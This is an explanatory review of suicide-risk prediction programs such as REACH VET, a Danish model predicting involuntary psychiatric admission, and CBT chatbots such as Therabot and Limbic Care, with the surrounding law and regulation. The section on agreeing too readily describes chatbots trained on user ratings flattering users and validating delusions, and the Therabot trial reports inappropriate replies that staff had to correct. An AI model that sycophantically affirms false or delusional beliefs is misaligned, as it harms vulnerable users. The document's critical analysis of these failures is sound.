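A health service can compute a risk score for every patient from the diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions already in its records. Patients do not have to wear a watch, answer questions or agree to anything, and many never learn that they have a score. The main attraction is that a score can identify people who hide suicidal thoughts or do not have them on the day someone asks. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system were among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts.

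### How REACH VET chooses whom to flag

The VA has used such a score nationwide since early 2017, in a program called REACH VET. Once a month, software scores every patient who has used VA care in the past two years, about six million people. The original model was a logistic regression with 61 variables, including earlier suicide attempts. Nextgov/FCW (2024) also lists demographics, diagnoses, medications, use of services, and combinations such as marital status with gender. The researchers had started with 381 variables and found that a much shorter list identified high-risk patients about as well.

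The program flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each VA facility. Because the cut-off is a rank rather than a fixed level of risk, the number of flags stays much the same from month to month, and a veteran with the same score could be flagged at one hospital but not at another.

A coordinator at each facility sees the flagged patients on a dashboard, identifies the clinician who knows each one best and notifies that clinician. The clinician must review the patient's care, consider changes, contact the patient and record these steps. Changes might include more frequent contact, help with coping, or a safety plan for what the patient will do in a crisis.

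Staff took time to adopt these steps. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged veterans in March 2017 and 86% in December 2018. They reached about 32% and 61% of flagged veterans in those months. McCarthy's later figures imply that they were reaching about 88% by September 2021. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* reports that 98% were contacted in October 2020, but that figure probably includes unsuccessful attempts.

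### How often a REACH VET flag is right

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) reconstructed the program's risk scores for five months of 2018 and checked what happened to patients in the following 30 days. In an average month, the program flagged 6,276 of 6.28 million patients.

| Outcome within 30 days | All patients | Flagged patients | Flags that were right | Sensitivity |
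|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| Suicide attempt or death by suicide | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 14.5% |

About one flag in 1,850 preceded a suicide within the month. The rate is low partly because suicide is so rare. Even a perfect model would be right less than 3% of the time if it had to flag 6,276 people. Flagged veterans were still 19 times as likely as other patients to die by suicide, and about one in 19 attempted suicide or died by it. Over six months, roughly 0.28% of the flagged veterans in McCarthy and colleagues' evaluation died by suicide. A phone call and a review of someone's care are reasonable responses to that level of risk.

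A bigger limitation is that the program missed most suicides. About 176 of the 179 each month were among patients it had not flagged, so preventing every death in the flagged group would have lowered the monthly total by only 2%. Flagging the top 1% of patients by risk score would catch more of these patients, but staff would have to review the care of about 63,000 veterans a month.

The program was already running in 2018, so some of its apparent false alarms may have been people staff helped in time. Harris and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because evaluations have found no reduction in deaths.

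### Whether the outreach helped

The program's benefit is hard to measure because veterans often enter the top tier just after a crisis, and many would improve over the next few months anyway. The VA introduced the program everywhere without a randomised trial. To separate its effect from ordinary recovery, McCarthy and colleagues compared flagged veterans with those in the next tier down (the top 0.3% to 0.1%). They also compared both tiers with veterans who would have been in them in 2014 and 2015, before the program existed.

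The table compares the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt in the six months before and the six months after they entered the tier.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Next tier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program | Fell 7 points | Fell 3 points |
| During the program | Fell 10 points | Fell 4 points |

The program reduced attempts by an estimated 2 percentage points. This is less than the 10-point fall in the top tier because attempts there also fell by 7 points when nobody was contacting these veterans, and attempts in the next tier fell slightly faster during the program years.

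McCarthy and colleagues' main result is a 5-point reduction, adjusted for age and sex. The adjustment more than doubles the estimate, which is odd because the groups were similar in age and sex, so the unadjusted figure seems safer. The groups' attempt rates were also following slightly different trends before anyone was flagged, which weakens the comparison. In the program's favour, staff in closer contact with veterans should hear about more attempts, so better recording is unlikely to explain the fall. The evaluation also covers the first two years, when many flagged veterans never got a call.

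Flagged veterans completed about one extra outpatient appointment per three people over six months. They had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and those without a recent safety plan were more likely to get one.

The evaluation found no effect on deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect on suicide or on deaths from all causes. At two years, the estimated suicide risk was 8% lower with the program, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients. The program may therefore save some lives, but there is no good evidence that it does.

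Congress has nevertheless urged the VA, in the department's funding law for 2026, to make more use of predictive modeling for suicide prevention. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), which describes the law, reports that REACH VET has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017. Government Executive (2025) describes other VA projects, including software that searches the clinical notes of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder for signs of suicidal thinking, and a tool that identifies veterans who have both access to a gun and an active opioid use disorder.

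### Fairness to women and other groups

An investigation by The Markup (2024) and The Fuller Project found that the VA's REACH VET model favoured white men. The model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no comparable group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both linked to suicide among women veterans. VA officials said they had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables. The Markup reported that Senator Jon Tester then introduced a bill to make the VA change the model.

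The VA began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. Its inputs include sexual trauma and partner violence but no longer include race or ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says that researchers developed it using 650 variables and data from more than 7 million veterans, and that it finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups.

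A model's list of inputs is a poor guide to whether it is fair. The old model had no variable for trouble with the law, yet Harris and colleagues found that it flagged 1.5% of veterans who had recently used VA services for people in the criminal legal system, 15 times the overall rate. It also caught 28% of suicide attempts and deaths in this group, compared with 14.5% among all patients. Other information in their records evidently stood in for the missing variable. The old model also had no variable for sexual trauma, which was a good reason to suspect that it missed women, but only comparing its sensitivity in women and men could confirm this. Removing race from the inputs does not guarantee equal treatment either, because variables such as diagnoses and use of services may differ by race.

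The outcome a model is trained to predict also affects whom it flags. The original model was trained on suicide deaths, and people who die by suicide are more often male than those who survive an attempt. Harris and colleagues suggest trying a model trained on attempts as well, which would probably flag more women. Neither choice is neutral, because training on deaths alone gives more weight to preventing deaths, while adding attempts gives more weight to preventing a much more common kind of harm.

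Adding sexual trauma to the model helps only when a patient's record mentions it. About one in three women veterans tell a VA provider that they experienced sexual trauma, but anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three may have experienced it. The new model could so underestimate the risk of women who have not told the VA, perhaps because they do not trust it.

### What patients think about being scored

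The fullest account of patients' views comes from Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*. They interviewed 62 patients at three US health systems, about 43% of those invited. One system was only considering a suicide-risk model, and two were trying one out:

| Health system | Patients flagged | What staff did |
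|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente Northwest | None yet | Researchers asked patients with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt how they would feel about a model |
| Kaiser Permanente Washington | Top 5% | A clinician asked standard questions about suicide at the patient's next mental health appointment |
| HealthPartners | Top 2.5% | A case manager phoned the patient and asked the same questions |

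These two cut-offs are far looser than the VA's, which makes sense if a flag leads only to a few extra questions for people already in mental health care or case management.

Of the 62 patients, 42 reacted positively, 12 were ambivalent and 8 did not support the idea. Supporters often saw a suicide score as no different from a score for heart disease, and some assumed their health system already used their records this way. Some thought the moral duty to prevent suicide justified the model.

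Thirteen people said, without being prompted, that contacting patients could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. One feared "focusing on that too much" after learning of a high score. Thirteen people, only one of whom had also raised the first concern, worried about coercion, inappropriate treatment or legal trouble. Some had been through a forced hospital stay or a police visit to check on them. One said their first thought would be "what are you going to do to me?" Another had tried to buy life insurance and feared that insurers would use such information to refuse people coverage.

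Patients also noted that health records may poorly describe, or leave out, family history, alcohol use, access to guns and the experience of long-term pain. One patient pointed out that people may hide risk factors because they fear being sent to hospital.

Neither of the two pilot systems told patients about the model. Staff used the flag as a prompt for questions they already asked, and most of the patients interviewed there did not know that a model had flagged them. The researchers could therefore ask them only about a recent conversation about suicide. Patients already in mental health care or case management expected such questions and mostly appreciated them, especially from a clinician who was comfortable with the subject. These findings about the conversations are encouraging, but they cannot show how patients feel when they learn that a model prompted the conversation.

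An earlier survey of 1,357 members of a large health system, which Yarborough and colleagues summarise, also found support in principle. Respondents worried about privacy, stigma and strain on their relationship with their clinician, and wanted only clinicians they trusted to see the result. Keeping the score secret avoids an awkward conversation, but a patient who finds out later may be less willing to confide in that clinician again. Staff could say that the service regularly reviews records to see who might need more support, and that this is one reason they are calling.

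### Predicting involuntary admission in Denmark

*Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning* (Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts which psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region will later be admitted to hospital against their will. The researchers used records from about 18,000 patients. The model makes its prediction on the day a voluntary patient leaves hospital and covers the next 180 days.

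The model uses 1,828 variables. Some come from structured records, such as diagnoses, medicines, blood tests and previous use of restraint, and 1,134 come from the text of clinical notes. The software counts common words and word pairs, and converts each note into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The best version uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it.

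Earlier detention, suicide-risk ratings and the words "police" and "self-harm" were among the most useful predictors. A simpler version of the model associated the word "Thursday" with lower risk, which is hard to explain. Diagnoses, age and sex alone predicted poorly.

The researchers left out patients who had been admitted involuntarily in the previous two years, because staff would already know that they were at risk. Including these patients raised the AUC during development from 0.79 to 0.91, but much of that gain would have come from identifying risks that clinicians already knew about.

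On patients it had not seen, the model had an AUC of 0.84. When it flagged 5% of discharges, the results were:

| | Involuntary admission within 180 days | No involuntary admission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 109 | 192 | 301 |
| No flag | 168 | 5,541 | 5,709 |
| Total | 277 | 5,733 | 6,010 |

About 36% of flags were followed by an involuntary admission, compared with about 3% of discharges without a flag. The share of correct flags was far higher than for REACH VET or most of the relapse predictors. One reason is that 4.6% of all discharges were followed by an involuntary admission, while only about 0.003% of VA patients die by suicide in a month.

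The model still missed most cases. Several discharges can precede the same involuntary admission, so the 277 cases in the table represent 136 separate admissions. The model flagged at least one discharge before 49 of these. Flagging 10% of discharges would raise that to 70 but add 263 false alarms, about 13 for each extra admission caught.

These figures may be slightly optimistic. The AUC was higher on the final test than in development, which is unusual and suggests some luck, as Perfalk and colleagues acknowledge. The test patients also came from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, and accuracy tended to decline as a model aged.

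For the admissions that the model caught, the first correct flag came a median of 70 days in advance. Staff could use that time to write a crisis plan with the patient, setting out what the patient wants to happen if they become very ill. Perfalk and colleagues argue that the model is accurate enough to consider using because such plans are cheap and probably have few side effects. This argument is reasonable if the flag leads only to a plan. But a doctor who later saw the flag might treat it as a reason to detain the patient, as some CONNECT participants feared, and the prediction would then have caused the outcome it predicted.

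Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention* describes the model as a step towards helping patients before they become ill enough to need involuntary admission. No patients or members of the public took part in the study. Patients could have told the researchers whether they would want a crisis plan because of a score, and who should see it.

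The same records predict some outcomes better than others. HealthDay's *Machine Learning May Predict Progression to Serious Mental Illness* reports on another Danish model, built to identify patients who would later get a first diagnosis of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Its AUC on test data was 0.64. When it flagged 4% of cases, it caught 9.3% of those diagnoses, only about twice as many as random flagging would.

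### Does a leaflet make patients trust these tools?

The Danish researchers asked patients about such tools in a separate online experiment in 2023. They invited 6,000 adult patients from the region's psychiatric services, and 992 (about 17%) completed the survey. Two patients had commented on the materials beforehand.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group of 330 saw four slides explaining how a machine learning tool works and could help clinicians. A second group of 343 saw four slides about how clinicians normally make decisions, and a third group of 319 saw no slides. Everyone then rated statements about trust and distrust from 0 to 10.

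Trust was 5% higher among people who read about machine learning than among those who read about ordinary decisions (95% confidence interval 1% to 9%), and 4% higher than among those who read nothing. Distrust was 3% to 4% lower. The difference in trust was small (about d = 0.2, calculated from the published test statistics). The researchers measured trust right after people read the slides, so the effect may not have lasted. The effect was also weaker or absent among men and among people with psychotic and some other disorders.

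The survey excluded anyone receiving coercive treatment, whose views would be especially relevant to a model that predicts involuntary admission. Respondents strongly wanted an explanation of the basis for any recommendation (median rating 10 out of 10) and worried that mistakes in their records would lead to wrong recommendations (median 8).

Greater trust is a strange goal for a leaflet about tools that are often wrong. The slides covered machine learning in general, so they would presumably have raised trust in a useless model as much as in a good one. A patient may understand the tool better but trust it less after learning that about two in three flags are false alarms and that it misses most involuntary admissions.

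Information can still correct unfounded fears. Someone who thinks a computer can send them to hospital might refuse a helpful conversation about a crisis plan, and a leaflet could explain that a clinician makes that decision. The best way to test a leaflet would be to ask readers afterwards roughly how often the tool is wrong, who sees the result and how to object. An honest leaflet may raise or lower their trust, depending on how good the tool is.

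*Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services* describes a companion experiment in which basic information also increased trust among staff. Such information could encourage over-reliance if it leaves out error rates.

### What data protection law gives a patient

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires hospitals to tell patients what they use their data for. A general privacy notice is usually enough, so a hospital could score a patient at every discharge without anyone mentioning it to them. Patients can request a copy of their data, which should normally include a stored score, but they are unlikely to do so if they don't know the score exists.

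Patients can also object when a public hospital uses their data as part of its public duties. They must give reasons related to their own situation, and the hospital must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. This right is much weaker than the simple opt-out that participants in the CONNECT interviews wanted.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes on its own if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A flag that a clinician reviews will usually fall outside this rule. But in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. A hospital that detained patients largely because of a flag could therefore break the rule even if a doctor signed the form. Offering every flagged patient a crisis plan probably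 would not break it, because the effect on them is small.

The UK relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, but it kept strict limits on automated decisions that use health data. A decision now counts as automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it. A clinician who approves every flag without reading the record would not be meaningfully involved.

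American patients have fewer rights over how their records are used. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets hospitals use records to treat patients and run their services without asking their permission. Patients can ask a hospital to restrict this use, but the hospital can usually refuse.

### Medical-device rules and the EU AI Act

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which includes prediction and prognosis. Software that informs decisions about treatment usually needs an independent check before sale. A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients can avoid this check under certain conditions, for example if no equivalent product on the market would meet their needs. The Danish model might qualify, since researchers in the region's own psychiatric service built it.

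US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. Such a review is difficult when a score uses 61 variables, and harder when it uses 650. The US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on this kind of software in January 2026. Great Britain still bases its rules on older EU law, which let makers certify much medical software themselves. Its regulator, the MHRA, has been preparing stricter rules.

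The EU's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, check their data for bias, document how the system works and make sure that people can oversee it. Medical software that needs an independent check counts as high-risk. So do certain listed uses, such as emergency triage and some systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

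The Act will also require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the listed uses. A hospital whose risk score is high-risk solely because it is a medical device will not have this duty. A tool that a hospital builds for its own patients under the exemption may not count as high-risk. After August 2028, many psychiatric patients could therefore still have a score they don't know about, unless their hospital chooses to tell them.

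## Conversational AI that delivers CBT

A chatbot that delivers CBT takes over part of the treatment, which the predictors described so far leave to people. It asks about a problem, explains a technique and works through an exercise with the patient, by typed message or by phone. In the scheme Miner and colleagues set out in 2019, this moves AI from informing a clinician's care to delivering care, with or without a clinician's supervision.

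*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) describes a trial in which software wrote the feedback that a therapist would normally write to online CBT patients, and a psychologist reviewed it. The 263 participants received either this feedback or a human therapist's. The researchers told some of them the wrong source, because patients' beliefs about who wrote the feedback could also affect the outcome.

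Chatbots built as treatment also differ from companion apps, which offer friendly conversation. The team behind Therabot, a treatment chatbot, described companion apps as engaging but "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

### How a CBT chatbot works

Most earlier CBT chatbots used rules to match what the user typed to replies that a person had written in advance. *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms* reviewed 16 randomised trials from 2018 to 2025, with 2,875 participants. All 16 programs used rules, and only one also used generative AI. A scripted program can send only replies that its developers have approved, but it handles unexpected answers badly.

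A generative chatbot uses a language model to compose each reply. Developers can adapt the model to therapy by training it, as the Therabot team at Dartmouth College did with a training set based on psychotherapy and CBT practice. Developers can also control a general-purpose model with instructions and checks, as the London company Limbic does in its app, Limbic Care.

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, describe how Limbic Care handles a user's message. Separate machine learning models first check the message for signs of a crisis and for clinical questions, and the software adjusts its instructions to the language model based on the results. If the user asks about a technique, the software retrieves an answer from a library of checked material instead of letting the language model write one. If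 it detects a crisis, it directs the user to crisis services. The software also checks the language model's replies.

The app offers open conversation, lessons, CBT exercises and "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a problem with the user and then recommends an exercise. For example, someone who cancels a dinner because "they all find me boring" might get a thought record, a worksheet for comparing a belief with the evidence. To choose the exercise, the chatbot has to classify the user's state, so it contains a kind of predictor. SilverCloud's team had avoided recommending modules even to supporters, and in a guided session no supporter can overrule a bad recommendation.

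Limbic's newer phone service, Unpacked, has clinicians ready to step in, which is different from directing someone to a crisis line. They receive safety alerts in real time and can take over the treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* reports that they also review session content and remain responsible for each patient.

### The Therabot trial

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, NEJM AI, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, called Therabot. The team used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. It randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day, and they could also start a conversation whenever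 they liked. On average, they used it for more than six hours in total.

| Symptoms | Average fall after eight weeks, Therabot | Average fall after eight weeks, waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 7.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Anxiety | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Eating disorder concerns | 10.2 points | 3.7 points |

The three scales differ, so the rows are not comparable with one another. All three differences between the groups were statistically significant.

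Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports falls of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating disorder concerns. These percentages describe only the people who had Therabot. Depression scores in the waiting-list group fell by more than half as much as in the Therabot group, so the chatbot contributed at most about 3.7 points. Even that may overstate its effect, since people who respond to an advertisement for a new treatment and then have to wait for it may be disappointed.

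Staff read the conversations after the messages had gone out, so any correction came after the participant had read the bad advice. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from Therabot, such as medical advice, or about once for every four users in a month. Because staff were monitoring the chatbot, the trial's results do not show how safe Therabot would be alone.

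The researchers do not recommend using such software without clinician oversight, and they warn that unsupervised generative AI can become dangerous for people in a crisis.

### Limbic Care against a workbook

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the chatbot app Limbic Care is better than a digital workbook with the same CBT course, of the kind that NHS Talking Therapies gives patients. A comparison with a waiting list would have shown only whether the app was better than nothing. The researchers recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores, none of whom was in therapy. After excluding nine people who had seen both versions, they analysed 322 with the app and 209 with the workbook. Nobody guided either group, and participants were paid for completing surveys but not for using the materials.

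| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 61 | 16 |
| Average fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Average fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

People used the app almost four times as long but did not improve more. The differences in symptoms were not statistically significant, and a further analysis found the results about six times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did.

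Neither group used its materials much. An hour over six weeks is ten minutes a week, and the average workbook user spent 16 minutes in total, although about 10% printed the workbook and may have read it on paper. Sixteen minutes of reading is unlikely to have caused a three-point fall in anxiety. Many people probably volunteered when they felt especially bad and would have improved anyway. McFadyen and colleagues reply that anxiety fell more than it usually does in people on waiting lists, and that people who used either version more improved faster. But feeling better may also make it easier to do the exercises.

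The team is more hopeful about the guided sessions. App users who completed more of them had larger falls in anxiety, though not in depression. Users chose whether to do these sessions, so their motivation could explain the difference. The team presents this result as a hypothesis to test.

The trial's researchers had registered therapy completion as a main outcome but replaced it with time spent, because they could not track which workbook pages people viewed. They had also planned to test whether the app was no worse than the workbook, but instead tested whether it was better. The registry entry dates from 10 June 2024, five days after they invited participants to start. Limbic made the app and employed members of the research team, but bias in its favour is less of a worry because the result on symptoms was unfavourable.

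The evidence from the NHS is weaker. To plan the trial, the researchers used records from 240 patients who had CBT in a Talking Therapies service that offered the app. The 147 who chose to log in improved by about 0.8 points more on the GAD-7 than the 93 who never did. Patients who install an extra app may already be more committed to treatment, and the American trial, which assigned people at random, found no such gap. The settings differ, though, because the NHS patients also had a therapist, who might have made the exercises more useful.

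### Trials against other treatments

The largest recent comparison with human therapy was published in JAMA Network Open in 2026. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial that compared a conversational AI platform with face-to-face group therapy and a control group. According to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, the 995 participants were university students with psychological distress, and the control group was on a waiting list. Anxiety scores were 2.17 points lower with the AI than with group therapy at the end of the trial (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67). Depression outcomes were similar.

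The AI's advantage over the waiting list was 2.15 points, almost the same as its advantage over group therapy with human therapists, so group therapy apparently did nothing for anxiety in this trial. Because the AI beat an ineffective version of group therapy, we can infer little from the result about how it would compare with a good course of individual CBT.

In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner test of whether a human makes a difference. They assigned 90 anxious young adults to a CBT chatbot, to peer counsellors whom participants believed to be AI, or to no treatment. But with 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so a chatbot could be considerably worse than a counsellor without the difference showing up in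 the results.

It is also unclear how much specialised design improves a chatbot. Kuta (2026) compared a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, a different approach from CBT, with ChatGPT and with assessment alone. The therapy chatbot had better average results for depression and anxiety, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials for depression and found a moderate benefit (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). Across eight trials for anxiety, the effect was close to zero (d = 0.03), and the confidence interval excluded a benefit larger than about 0.15. The depression results varied widely between trials, so the average is a poor guide to how well any particular chatbot works.

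A British trial comparing a program called Nook with standard CBT should give a clearer answer. It is registered with ISRCTN as *Evaluating the efficacy of an AI-delivered, neurosymbolic, human-supervised digital intervention*. Nook is "neurosymbolic" because it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The trial will test whether Nook is "non-inferior" after nine weeks, meaning that its results are not worse than those of CBT by more than a set margin. Syfrah, which republishes registry entries, lists a target of 400 participants aged 16 to 64. Clinicians will supervise Nook, so a good result would support only supervised use.

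### What patients and clinicians say

Chatbots appeal to patients mainly because they are available. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes an estimate that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 people with depression or anxiety. A chatbot can reply even at 3 a.m. Many patients also value the sense of anonymity, according to ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices*. Someone ashamed of a thought may find it easier to type it to software than to tell a person.

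NHS patients who used Limbic Care alongside group therapy found it most useful for talking through problems to understand them better and for learning to apply CBT techniques in daily life (Habicht, 2025). In the American trial, users rated the app easier to use and much more personal than the workbook, but not more useful or satisfying. Their trust in AI wellbeing apps rose over the six weeks. Both the app and workbook groups became more likely to consider seeing a human therapist, so the app did not seem to discourage people from seeking human help.

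These views come from people who agreed to try a chatbot. Participants in the Bristol design study of online CBT wanted to know that somebody would read what they wrote. A chatbot responds to everything a patient writes, but that may not satisfy a patient who wants another person to know what they are going through.

Clinicians who develop chatbots tend to present them as an addition to human care. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, says there is "no replacement for in-person care" but too few providers. Some professional bodies want firmer limits. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers welcomed a state law restricting AI therapy as a win for "public protection and professional integrity". Its members also have an interest in keeping therapy a job for licensed people, but their safety concerns may still be valid.

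Patients' worries about chatbots differ from their worries about predictors. People facing relapse prediction mostly feared what others would do with a flag, such as detaining them or alarming their family, and they could fear this even if the system never communicated with them. A chatbot's reply can harm a patient directly, before any staff member knows. Patients choose what to tell a chatbot, which gives them more control than passive sensing does, but they may disclose far more than they would in a questionnaire. A transcript might include details of an affair, drug use or a relative's illness, in the patient's own words.

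Supervision also creates a conflict between privacy and safety. A patient may confide in a chatbot because no person is reading the messages, but the Therabot trial was safer because staff read all of them. To be honest with patients, a service would tell them before the first conversation who can read their messages and what would lead someone to call them, even if some patients then hold back.

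### Agreeing too readily and missing a crisis

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. This is a particular problem in CBT, which depends on gently questioning beliefs. A chatbot that only sympathises when a user says "they all find me boring" has failed at the main task, even if the user finds the conversation pleasant.

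It can be dangerous for a chatbot to agree with a delusion. If someone writes that the neighbours are sending messages through the wall, asking what the messages mean treats the belief as true, and each further reply can build on it. One woman in the Facebook study relied on her husband to tell her whether a voice was real, which a chatbot cannot do because it receives only what she types. The trials by Heinz and McFadyen recruited people for depression, anxiety or eating problems, so they provide little evidence about how either chatbot responds to psychosis.

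User ratings are a poor way to detect this kind of failure. Participants in the Limbic trial rated 1,222 conversations, calling half of them helpful, 9% unhelpful and one harmful. A therapist who reviewed the one rated harmful judged the chatbot's behaviour harmless. These ratings suggest that the app rarely upset people, but a person with a delusion would probably rate a reply as helpful if it confirmed the delusion.

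In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues propose testing the conversations themselves. Their software scores a chatbot's replies over several exchanges using the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which measures how well a therapist uses CBT techniques. It assesses safety separately, which makes sense because a chatbot could deliver a CBT exercise correctly but miss a hint that the user is suicidal. The automated scores also need checking against clinicians' judgements, since the scoring model can make mistakes too.

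Recognising a crisis is a prediction problem, so there will be false alarms and missed cases. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages come from someone in danger, and that a crisis check has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It would catch 95 of those 100 messages but also flag 999 others, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. Real crises are also rare compared with ordinary messages about feeling low.

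Showing a helpline number after every flag is easy, but a patient who sees one each time they mention sadness may feel brushed off and stop mentioning it. Phoning patients after every flag would need far more staff. A second, more careful check could help decide which flags go to a clinician, who could read the surrounding conversation before calling. Services would also need to search unflagged conversations for missed cases.

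The existing trials are too small and too selective to show how well chatbots handle crises. McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one adverse event, such as an illness or family conflict, and none was serious. With 322 app users, the true rate of serious events could still be almost 1% over six weeks, even in this lower-risk group.

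### The FDA's position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or diagnose a psychiatric condition (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). A company that offers similar software for general wellbeing may therefore escape review. The advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, but general-purpose AI tools were outside the scope of the meeting (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). According to ICT&health, the committee warned that generative AI mental health devices may invent information, show bias, leave out clinically important facts or become less accurate over time.

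According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from an app company, the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by late September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA has cleared some non-conversational prescription apps for mental illness, including one in July 2026 for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation.

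In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a non-binding discussion paper on generative AI devices in general and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after sale. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes the FDA paper's proposed way of judging risk, which considers how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Under that approach, a chatbot that treats suicidal patients on its own would rank as far riskier than one that explains a breathing exercise. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

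Some patients can get an AI therapist through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies supply devices without the usual authorisation while they collect data on outcomes and safety. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work. Four companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Two of them, Limbic and SonderMind, offer mental health products.

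Limbic's entry is Unpacked, in which a voice agent gives 20-minute CBT sessions by phone to people with depression or anxiety on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. Patients can use a landline, so they don't need a smartphone or an internet connection. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that devices in the pilot must be for treatment under a clinician's supervision, and that providers must get enhanced consent and tell patients that the device is part of the pilot. These patients will therefore know more about the software used in their care than most people with a risk score in their health record.

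Medicare pays providers in the linked program for results, and Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says the rates are low enough to require new technology. He says AI lets the company treat many more patients per clinician. Each clinician then has more sessions to review and more alerts to answer, and nobody has established how many patients one person can safely supervise.

### Illinois and other states

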